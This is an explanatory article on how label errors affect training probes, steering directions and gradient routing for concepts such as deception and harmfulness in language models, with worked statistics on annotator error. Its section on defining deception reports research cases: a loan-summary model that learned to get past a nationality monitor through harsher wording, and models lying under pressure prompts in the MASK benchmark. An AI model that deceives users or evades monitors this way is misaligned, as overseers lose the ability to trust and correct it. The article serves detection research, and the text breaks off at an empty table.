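# How accurate labels must be to teach a model abstract concepts such as deception and harmfulness

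## Labels, errors and internal representations

Developers can teach language models abstract concepts using texts that a person or another model has labelled as showing the concept or not. For concepts such as deception and harmfulness, many of these labels are wrong. How much this matters depends on which labels are wrong and how the developer uses the labels.

Suppose a developer has a million answers from a model, each labelled "deceptive" or "not deceptive", and a tenth of the labels are wrong. The developer wants the model to have an internal representation of deception that the developer can find, read and perhaps change, rather than just a filter that sorts answers. The developer can't judge from the 10% error rate alone whether the labels are good enough for that.

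### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the most studied of these lists is the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so the list at any layer is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of the layers so far. This list is a vector, h, typically with several thousand entries, and the space of such vectors is called the activation space. A representation of something is the pattern of activations the network uses to encode it.

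*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Its examples include dogs and words of praise. Deception would qualify if the network's encodings of a forged invoice and of a lying witness's testimony have something in common. A single entry of h rarely corresponds to one concept, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of all the entries.

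The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction, written φ here, can stand for a concept. The projection of h onto φ, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, should measure how strongly the concept is present. Adding αφ to h, where α sets the size of the change, should shift the model's output towards the concept. The simplest way to obtain φ from labels is to average the activations of all answers labelled deceptive and subtract the average for all other answers, so every wrong label puts an answer into the wrong average.

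Not every concept is represented as a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as models that encode the days of the week around a circle. The survey's table of concepts with reported directions includes deception and harmful behaviour, but that entry rests on one study of one model, and Lee and colleagues insist that any such claim holds only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. This restriction is serious for deception, because a direction derived from white lies about surprise parties may not be the direction for financial fraud. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation, and most of the methods below rely on it to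 some degree.

### Three uses of labels

The least invasive way to use labels is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual method of running the model on every labelled text, saving the last token's activations at one layer, and fitting a classifier (most simply a logistic regression) to predict the labels from them. It uses the last token because the model has by then processed everything before it. The weights of the fitted regression are a direction in activation space. A probe can only find what the network already encodes, and wrong labels may yield a misplaced direction but cannot damage the network. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses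 it when writing an answer. Establishing that requires intervening on the activations and observing the output.

A concept bottleneck model is trained on examples that each consist of an input, a list of yes-or-no concepts and an output. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another computes the output from those predictions. Changing a predicted concept can therefore change the output without any retraining. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an animal classifier in which changing "has stripe" from yes to no can turn the prediction from zebra to horse. A developer worried about deception might choose concepts such as "asserts something false" and "withholds a fact the user needs", and have the network use them to decide whether to release an answer. But someone must name the concepts in advance and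 label every one of them on every example. Park and colleagues note that annotators make mistakes, disagree on subjective cases and differ in expertise. Any errors in their labels affect how the network learns to predict the concepts, and the output depends on those predictions. If the named concepts leave out something the task requires, the model will be less accurate even with perfect labels.

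Gradient routing uses a label to choose which part of a network learns from an example, and the network never has to predict the label. In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient, a small correction to each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers). In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of those corrections according to the label, so that examples of the chosen kind mainly change a region that the developer has set aside. The developer can later delete that region or monitor how strongly it activates. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the treatment depends on how confident the labeller was. Examples confidently labelled as the target update only the reserved parameters. Those confidently labelled as something else pass through the network with the reserved parameters switched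 off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain examples update all the parameters as usual. If the target is deception, a deceptive answer confidently mislabelled as honest therefore updates only the parameters outside the reserved region, where the developer did not want deception to be learned. Cloud and colleagues argue that discarding the labelled examples instead would do nothing about the examples that the labels miss, whereas a reserved region may absorb some of what the network learns from them.

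### Counting the errors

Saying that a tenth of the labels are wrong doesn't fully describe the errors. Suppose the truth is known for each of a hundred of the developer's answers.

| | Labelled "deceptive" | Labelled "not deceptive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really deceptive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not deceptive | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Ten labels are wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that the labeller marked as deceptive, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that the labeller marked as deceptive, here 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. Precision is the share of "deceptive" labels that are right, here 16 out of 22, or 73%. So although 90% of all the labels are correct, more than a quarter of the "deceptive" labels are wrong. Precision can fall much further below the true-positive rate. Shilov and colleagues cite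 a classifier for hazardous biology texts with a true-positive rate of 98% and a precision of 44%, which means that more than half of the texts it flags are not hazardous biology texts.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose that only one answer in a hundred is deceptive and the labeller keeps the same two rates. In a million answers, the labeller then correctly labels 8,000 of the 10,000 deceptive ones and wrongly labels 74,250 of the 990,000 honest ones as deceptive. Precision falls to about 10%, but the overall share of wrong labels improves from 10% to 7.6%, so that share alone is a poor way to judge a dataset.

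The remaining measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), applies to anything that gives each answer a score, such as a probe. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so a probe that scores the deceptive answer higher in 1,440 of them has an AUC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the labels themselves are treated as scores of 1 and 0, with each tie counted as half a win, their AUC is 0.86. AUC requires no cut-off between "deceptive" and "not deceptive", and it does not change when deception becomes rarer, provided the score distributions for deceptive and honest answers stay the same. A probe can therefore have a high AUC even if most of the answers it flags as deceptive are honest.

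### Random and patterned errors

Label noise is all the wrong labels in a dataset, whatever their cause. An error is random if its probability doesn't depend on the example's content, except perhaps on its true class. In the simplest case, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In a slightly more general case, the probability differs between classes, such as deceptive and honest answers. An error is patterned if its probability depends on the content in other ways. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect patterned errors, which is that hard or ambiguous examples are mislabeled more often than clear ones.

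The six false positives in the table could be random or patterned. A tired annotator might have pressed the wrong key on six unrelated answers. Or the annotator might mark every role-play answer as deceptive, and all six might be answers in which a user asked for a villain and the model wrote the villain's lies. The counts and rates would be the same in both cases, but a network trained on the second set can fit its labels better by learning "deceptive or role-play" than by learning deception. Random errors mostly increase the number of examples a developer needs, whereas patterned errors can teach a different concept, however many examples there are.

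*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses two error rates for each possible content x: the chance that a real case gets a negative label, and the chance that a non-case gets a positive one. The two must add up to less than 1 for the label to be useful evidence of the truth. Equivalently, the true-positive rate must exceed the false-positive rate. Over the whole table the sum is 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.275, well below 1, but the condition must hold at every x, not only on average. For the annotator who marks all role-play as deceptive, the first rate within role-play is 0 and the second is 1, so the sum is 1 and the labels there carry no information about deception.

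Much of the theory of learning from noisy labels assumes random errors, because they are easier to analyse. Errors in real datasets probably don't fit this assumption. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, argue on statistical grounds that real-world noise is unlikely to depend on the class alone. Correct labels don't entirely remove the difficulty either. If most of the deceptive answers in a dataset happen to be sales pitches, the direction that separates the two classes will partly be a direction for sales pitches. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination by co-occurring factors in directions recovered from limited data.

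### A million rough labels or a thousand checked ones

The developer could instead pay experts to examine a thousand answers carefully. This trusted set would have more accurate labels than a full dataset, in which all million answers are labeled and some labels are wrong, but the full dataset would contain many more kinds of deception, including rare ones. The developer needs a trusted set even if no model trains on it, because the error rates in the table above can be measured only by checking some of the million labels against the truth.

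The developer also needs checked labels to choose between methods. Developers normally hold back part of the data and keep whichever probe scores best on it. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this method is unreliable when the held-back labels are corrupted too. Patterned errors can lead the developer to choose the wrong probe. If role-play is routinely labelled as deceptive, for example, a probe that has learned "deceptive or role-play" will score higher on the held-back labels than one that has learned deception. A small checked set is less useful when the concept is rare. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a random sample of a thousand will contain about ten deceptive answers, too few to estimate the true-positive rate precisely.

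### What "usable" can mean

A representation is usable in the weakest sense if it ranks new, unlabelled answers so that deceptive ones tend to score higher than honest ones. That is enough for a monitor that sends the highest-scoring answers to a human reviewer, and AUC on a trusted set measures this ranking directly.

A developer may also want to edit the representation with the expected effect. For example, pushing the activations away from deception should make the answers more candid without garbling them or causing the model to refuse harmless requests. A direction that ranks examples well may fail at this, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The difference between the average activations of the two classes, Δμ, ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter around their average. A good detector gives less weight to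 directions in which this scatter is large. Under standard assumptions, the best linear detector is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the matrix that records the scatter within the classes. This adjustment improves the ranking but tilts the direction away from Δμ, so the same labels yield different directions for detecting the concept and for changing it, except in special cases.

Removal has the strictest requirements. After the developer deletes the representation, the model should no longer be able to do what depended on it, and a little further training should not restore the ability. The network must therefore have no second copy of the representation elsewhere. Barez and colleagues caution, in the case of refusal, that finding one direction that controls a behaviour does not prove that it is the only one.

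Labels can be accurate enough for one of these purposes but not for another. At the table's error rates, a labeller of the developer's million answers would miss 40,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 60,000 honest ones. If the misses are random, a probe still has 160,000 correctly labelled deceptive answers to learn from, and its ranking may hardly suffer. The misses matter more for removal, because training on those 40,000 answers still builds deception into parameters that the developer intends to keep. If the 60,000 wrongly flagged answers are all role-play, the resulting direction may still rank new answers well, as long as few of them are role-play. But steering the model away from that direction may also stop it from writing villains.

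## Defining deception and harmfulness for annotators, and measuring their errors

The counts in the developer's table depend on somebody knowing which of the hundred answers were really deceptive. An annotator can tell whether an answer is written in French by reading it. But deception depends on what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve, which the text may not show, and harmfulness depends partly on whose standards the annotator applies. The developer therefore has to decide what makes a label correct before measuring how many labels are wrong.

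### A mistake, a role or a lie

Suppose a model tells a user that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1937. The model may have learned the wrong date. It may be playing a character who has the date wrong. Or it may have the right date available and give the wrong one because the earlier date suits the user's sales brochure. An annotator with a reference book can tell that the sentence is false, but not which of these happened.

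*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes from lies. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. A model with a false belief could therefore lie by saying something true, and a fact-checker would label that answer honest.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give more weight to purpose. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A carefully chosen true statement can therefore qualify, but a false statement made by reflex does not. They illustrate the difference with a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened.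 A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and only this kind of behaviour counts as strategic.

It is hard to place a trained model on that scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess habit, because the training task was so narrow, but think only further experiments could settle it. An experimenter could change what the audience seems to know and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and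 keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a routine. An annotator can't run this test on a transcript, and two answers with identical wording may deserve different labels.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

MASK is the most developed attempt to avoid this problem by measuring belief directly. Its 1,500 examples each concern a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Ren and colleagues first give the model a pressure prompt, which supplies a reason to misstate the answer. They then ask the question neutrally three times, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second language model, the judge, converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. An answer to the pressure prompt that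 contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Evasive answers go into a separate category, as do cases where the model has no consistent belief.

Unlike a fact-check, this procedure separates lies from false answers given out of ignorance. But it doesn't measure intent. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and they treat intent as part of the situation. They also leave out lies of omission. Their results also show that a label applies to a particular answer, not to its prompt. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples when they ran each pressure prompt once, and lied at least once on 63.0% when they ran each prompt ten times.

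To check the labels, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is some evidence that the model had the correct answer available, but much weaker evidence that it lied, since an actor would also admit after a play that his lines were false.

Smith and colleagues make a similar objection, using an example from MASK. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing the agent's posture and racing pulse, and assured the President that every document was safe. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts facts given in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. They asked several Google models whether prompts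 like these were likely to occur in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself may have made the models more likely to rate prompts as implausible.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. But after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its own identity. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but comparing it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

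von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the question of what a character believes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the belief of the default assistant, which they establish by sampling five answers under an ordinary system prompt. A model playing a conspiracy theorist therefore lies when it denies the Moon landing, even though the system prompt assigned it that role. They defend this on grounds of safety, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. The table applies the three definitions to some typical cases.

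| Answer | Contradicts the default assistant's belief | Lie by MASK's test | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated fact that the model has learned as true | No | No | No |
| A conspiracy-theorist character denies the Moon landing | Yes | Not tested, as MASK tries to exclude obvious role-play | Doubtful |
| A press statement gives a figure that the model knows is false | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the model takes the situation as real |
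| A true statement chosen to mislead | No | No | Yes |

An annotator who marks the conspiracy theorist as deceptive makes an error under one definition but not under another. The right definition depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to stop false claims from reaching users can reasonably adopt von Klinski and colleagues' definition. A developer who worries about a model misleading its developers needs a definition closer to strategic deception, and will find far fewer examples that anyone can label with confidence.

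### Whose standard of harm

Labelling harmfulness takes less guesswork about the model's internal state than labelling deception, but people disagree more about the standard. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had about 70 crowdworkers judge question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. A pair is safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The annotators judge the question and answer together, so a good answer to a dangerous question can make the pair safe. The guidelines cover many borderline cases. For example, telling a user that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine counts as unsafe, but a wildly wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe because the misinformation category covers only ethics, law and safety.

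The BeaverTails annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. When they ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness, they agreed on 60.91% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the questions came from a collection written to provoke bad answers, and annotators marked over half of the question-answer pairs as unsafe, so agreement on ordinary conversations could be quite different.

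Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more labels per item. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Each conversation still had 104 ratings, as well as a label from trust and safety experts. The majority's label differed from the experts' label on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%.

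The raters and the experts were probably applying different standards. Careless mistakes can hardly explain the disagreement, because if 104 people judged independently and each was right 70% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have recognised policy violations that most raters missed or didn't consider unsafe.

### One true label or a distribution

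Aroyo and colleagues argue for keeping every rater's vote. A conversation that 60 of 104 raters call unsafe would be labeled 0.58, and a probe can learn to predict that number instead of a yes or no. A majority vote would give this conversation the same label as one that all 104 raters call unsafe. It would also hide any consistent difference between groups of raters, which matters if the minority are the people the conversation insults. Keeping the votes also lets the developer decide later how many are enough to call something harmful.

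A distribution of labels describes a particular pool of raters, and a different pool may produce a different one. It also gives uninformed votes the same weight as informed ones. If an answer contains a dangerous chemical instruction that only a chemist would recognise, 103 "safe" votes from people who aren't chemists are little evidence that it is safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work. Estimating a distribution precisely is also expensive, because it takes many more raters than the three to five per item that most projects use. On an evenly divided vote, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four raters and about 5 with 104.

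Some uses of labels also require a decision about each example. Gradient routing has to send every example somewhere, but the variant that Shilov and colleagues describe has a place for uncertain examples, and those with tied votes could go there.

The developer can separate some of the error from the disagreement by giving annotators the same item again a few weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer for no reason was unsure or careless the first time, while one who repeats it and can give a reason probably disagrees with the others. For harmfulness, the remaining disagreement may mean there is no single true label, and keeping the distribution of labels seems better than taking the majority label. For deception, a divided vote usually means that the annotators lack evidence about the model, so the developer should run further tests on it before accepting 0.58 as the answer. Those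 tests won't always settle the question. Smith and colleagues, who treat a belief as whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, warn that several accounts of belief and intent may fit current language models equally well.

### Writing and piloting the rubric

The rubric should replace the abstract concept with narrower questions. In their first two weeks, Ji and colleagues asked annotators to judge safety and rank the answers in a single step. Researchers and annotators disagreed so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. After the team split the task in two and divided harm into the 14 categories, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found their judge model unreliable when they asked it directly whether a statement matched a belief, so they had it extract a value from each and used a program to compare the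 values.

For deception, annotators could answer whether the statement is false, whether the model gives a different answer when asked neutrally, whether the reader would recognise the statement as fiction, and what the model stood to gain. Recording the answers separately lets the developer change the definition later without relabelling everything. But more questions create more chances of a false alarm. If an annotator wrongly answers "yes" to each of 14 questions 2% of the time, independently, and a single "yes" labels the model's response harmful, about 25% of harmless responses get the wrong label.

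The developer must also decide what evidence annotators see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Smith and colleagues consider a label fairly safe when that reasoning states an intention to deceive. But if the rubric requires such a statement, annotators will label all unstated deception as honest, which is a patterned error. Developers face a similar choice about how strictly to test what a model believes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, keep only the examples whose correct answer the model knows, so that their labels don't confuse dishonesty with ignorance. In a spam-detection task, they counted the model as knowing the answer if it scored the correct reply higher than the wrong one by any margin. They admit that this includes cases where the model was close to guessing. A stricter rule would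 give cleaner labels but fewer examples, and the dataset would contain only easy cases.

A pilot shows whether people can apply the rubric. The contributors who wrote MASK's pressure prompts had to pass a quiz and could then submit only three tasks, which staff reviewed and sent back if necessary. Independent auditors later checked a random 10% of the finished tasks to keep the error rate below 5%. That figure applies only to the prompts, not to the labels on models' answers. The developer's pilot should contain plenty of role-play, outdated facts and misleading true statements, because the definitions differ on those cases.

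### What 82% agreement implies

The usual next step is to have two annotators label the same sample independently. Suppose each is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *a*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². If they agree 82% of the time, then

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.82, so *a*(1 − *a*) = 0.09, and *a* = 0.9.

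The value *a* = 0.1 also satisfies the equation, so the developer has to assume that the annotators do better than guessing. On these assumptions, the BeaverTails figure of 81.68% implies that each annotator's labels are just under 90% accurate.

Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to the accuracy of their "deceptive" labels when deception is rare. Suppose two annotators each have the error rates in the developer's table, a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 7.5%. If one in five answers is deceptive, they would agree on 82.5% of answers. If one in a hundred is deceptive, they would agree on 85.9%, even though the precision of their labels falls from 73% to about 10%. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for the agreement expected if both annotators gave out "deceptive" labels at the same rates but at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level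 agreement, and here it falls from 0.49 to 0.07.

Neither measure can detect errors that the annotators share. Suppose that 6% of the answers are role-play and that both annotators always mark role-play as deceptive, although it isn't under the developer's definition. On the other 94%, each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. They now agree on 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.82 = 83.1% of the answers, slightly more than before. The formula gives an accuracy of 90.7%, but the true accuracy is 0.94 × 0.9 = 84.6%.

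Agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on their accuracy. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so 82% agreement means that they are wrong at least 9% of the time on average. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 91%, but it could be much lower if they make the same errors. Shared errors are likely whenever annotators work from the same guidelines or have similar backgrounds, and Ji and colleagues say that their crowdworkers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the views in the data.

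### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

With three or more annotators, the developer can estimate each one's error rates separately. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 for combining doctors' records of the same patients. The unknown quantities are the share of answers that are deceptive and each annotator's true-positive and false-positive rates. The model assumes that, once the true class of an answer is fixed, the annotators' labels are independent of each other. The calculation goes as follows:

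1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being deceptive, namely the share of annotators who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Their average estimates how common deception is. An annotator's true-positive rate is the total probability on the answers that he or she marked as deceptive, divided by the total on all the answers that he or she labelled. The false-positive rate is the same calculation with the probabilities of being honest.
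3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each answer by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to better annotators. Suppose one answer in five is deceptive. Anna and Ben each have the error rates in the developer's table. Carl has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, so he is barely better than guessing. Anna and Carl mark an answer as deceptive and Ben doesn't. The odds that it is deceptive start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Anna's label multiplies them by 0.80/0.075, Ben's by 0.20/0.925 and Carl's by 0.60/0.40. The final odds are about 0.86, which is a probability of 46%, whereas a majority vote would have called the answer deceptive.

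Two annotators are not enough for this, because their yes-or-no labels provide only three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns. With three annotators, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. The agreement formula worked with two annotators only because it assumed a single accuracy for both of them and for both classes.

The independence assumption fails when annotators share errors. If three annotators as good as Anna all mistakenly mark a role-played villain as deceptive, the model gives a 99.7% probability that the label is correct. The model finds the hidden category that best explains the labels, so if everyone has been labelling falsehoods, that category will be falsehood rather than deception.

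Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, needs only one label per answer. It compares the labels with a classifier's predictions. The developer splits the data into parts and trains the classifier several times, so that the prediction for each answer comes from a classifier that never saw its label. Next comes a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class among answers carrying its label. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "deceptive" and 0.9 for "not deceptive". An answer labelled "not deceptive" that gets a probability of 0.75 for "deceptive" counts as a likely missed case. One that gets 0.6 reaches neither threshold and drops out of the count. (If an answer reaches both, the more probable class wins.)

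The method then scales the counts up to the whole dataset. Suppose that 600,000 of the 780,000 answers labelled "not deceptive" reach a threshold, and 30,000 of these reach the one for "deceptive". The method applies that 5% rate to all 780,000 labels and estimates that about 39,000 are wrong, close to the true figure of 40,000. It also lists suspect labels for someone to check. But it assumes that errors depend only on the true class. If annotators almost always mark role-play as deceptive, the classifier learns to do the same, and the method doesn't flag these errors. It may even flag the few role-play answers that someone labelled correctly.

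### Models as annotators

In several of these datasets, language models do much of the labelling. Ren and colleagues checked theirs by labelling 150 examples by hand at every step that used the judge model, and their final labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 92%. Von Klinski and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to judge answers from three models, including itself, and one of the researchers then checked the filtered dataset by hand. Ji and colleagues compared GPT-4's safety judgements with those of their human annotators. The two usually agreed, but less often on answers from models with weak safety training, which produced more of the unsafe material.

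A model can label a million answers consistently and cheaply. But if it labels everything twice, it will mostly repeat its errors, so high agreement between the two sets of labels is nearly worthless as evidence that they are correct. Different models may also share errors, since they learn from much the same text. MASK's reference answers came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person looked up the answer only if the two disagreed. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any mistake that both models make. Ren and colleagues also had the lead authors review nearly every example at the end.

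### Auditing against checked labels

A developer can find errors that annotators share only by comparing the labels with better evidence, because a second reading under the same rubric would repeat the rubric's mistakes. The trusted set provides this evidence. For deception, it consists of answers for which someone has tested what the model believes, ruled out role-play and varied the situation.

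Sampling the two labels separately is more efficient. Suppose the developer checks 500 of the 220,000 answers labelled "deceptive" and 500 of the 780,000 labelled "not deceptive", and finds 365 deceptive answers in the first sample and 26 in the second. Scaling up gives 160,600 deceptive answers labelled correctly and 40,560 labelled incorrectly, so the true-positive rate is about 80%. The same calculation for honest answers gives a false-positive rate of about 7.4%.

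Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of 26 missed cases. Sampling error alone could have made that count anything from about 16 to 36, which puts the true-positive rate between roughly 74% and 86%. If only one answer in a hundred were deceptive, checking 500 answers labelled "not deceptive" would find about one missed case. The developer would then do better to concentrate the checks on answers that a classifier or a second annotator flags as suspicious, and to correct the estimate for this selection.

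Auditors should also record the type of each answer, such as role-play, because error rates alone don't show whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. The first sample contains 135 honest answers that annotators labelled as deceptive. If nearly all of them are role-play, the errors follow a pattern.

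## How many labels random errors cost

Auditing the labels gives the developer two error rates. In the running example, a deceptive answer has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label and an honest one has a 7.5% chance. If those errors are random, the developer can make up for them with more labels and can work out how many more with short algebra.

### The ranking of examples

Let η(x) be the probability that an answer with content x is really deceptive. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a deceptive answer gets the label "not deceptive" (1 minus the true-positive rate), and ρ₀ the chance that an honest answer gets the label "deceptive" (the false-positive rate). An answer can carry the label "deceptive" because it is deceptive and the labeller got it right, or because it is honest and the labeller got it wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

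η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)·η(x) + ρ₀·(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)·η(x) + ρ₀.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) builds its analysis on this formula. With the developer's error rates, the formula becomes 0.725·η(x) + 0.075, which limits the probabilities to between 7.5% and 80%. An answer that is deceptive with probability 60% is labeled deceptive 51% of the time, and one at 30% is labeled deceptive 29% of the time. The order of the answers stays the same if ρ₁ + ρ₀ is below 1, as it must be for the labels to be informative, and reverses if the sum is above 1.

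A probe that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible therefore ranks answers in the same order as one trained on correct labels, provided it is flexible enough and has enough data. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work out how such a probe will score on noisy labels. Let α be the share of wrong labels among the answers labelled "deceptive", and β the share among those labelled "not deceptive". Then

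AUC on noisy labels = (1 − α − β)·(true AUC) + (α + β)/2.

In the developer's table, α is 6/22, or 27%, and β is 4/78, or 5%. A probe with a true AUC of 0.9 would score about 0.77 on held-back noisy labels, and even a perfect probe would score 0.84, so the developer shouldn't reject a probe for scoring in that range. If the errors are random, a better probe still has a higher expected score. The developer can therefore use held-back noisy labels to choose between probes, but would need more of them than of clean labels to detect a given difference.

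With more than two classes, training can succeed even when most labels are wrong. Suppose the developer sorts harmful answers into ten categories and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct category receives 20% of them and each wrong category only about 9%. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that the limit for K classes is a label error rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Below that limit, a network trained on the noisy labels approaches the lowest achievable error rate without any correction. The proof assumes that the network's predicted probabilities converge to the true probabilities of the noisy labels as the data grow. The result holds for unlimited data and doesn't give the number of examples needed for a particular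 error rate.

### The direction between two averages

The effect on the difference between the two groups' average activations, the simplest concept direction, can be worked out in the same way. Let μ₁ be the true average over deceptive answers and μ₀ the true average over honest ones. A share α of the answers labelled "deceptive" are really honest, and a share β of the rest are really deceptive. If the errors don't depend on content, the mislabelled honest answers are a random sample of honest answers, so their expected average is μ₀. Likewise, the mislabelled deceptive answers have an expected average of μ₁. The two group averages are then

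labelled "deceptive": (1 − α)·μ₁ + α·μ₀

labelled "not deceptive": β·μ₁ + (1 − β)·μ₀

and their difference is (1 − α − β)·(μ₁ − μ₀). This is the true difference made shorter, with its direction unchanged, whereas patterned errors could also turn it. In the developer's table it keeps 68% of its length.

The lost length weakens steering. Suppose a developer adds the measured difference to the activations of an honest answer to move them from the honest average to the deceptive one. With these labels, the activations would move only about two-thirds of the way. Dividing the difference by 1 − α − β restores its full length.

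Logistic regression, the more common way to fit a probe, has no such guarantee. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) starts from Long and Servedio's result that, on some datasets a linear classifier can separate perfectly, flipping labels at random at any rate above zero leaves logistic regression no better than guessing. The logistic loss increases the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, but it never falls below zero for examples on the right side. A few distant mislabelled examples can therefore strongly influence the boundary.

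As a remedy, van Rooyen and colleagues propose a loss in which the reward grows with distance just as the penalty does. For classes of equal size, minimising this loss gives the difference of averages. They also show that strong regularisation, a heavy penalty on large weights, pushes logistic regression towards the same solution. Long and Servedio constructed their datasets to make the method fail, so label noise may do much less harm with ordinary activations. Still, if a lightly regularised probe has a quite different direction from the difference of averages, label noise is one possible reason.

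### Paying with more data

Each group average is slightly off because it comes from a finite sample of answers. Wrong labels shrink the difference between the averages but don't reduce this sampling error, so the error becomes larger relative to the difference. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if the two groups keep the same sizes, finding the direction as accurately as with correct labels takes 1/(1 − α − β)² times as much data.

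For equally common classes with the same flip rate, α and β both equal that rate.

| Labels flipped in each class | Length of the difference that remains | Data needed, relative to correct labels | Correct labels that a million noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
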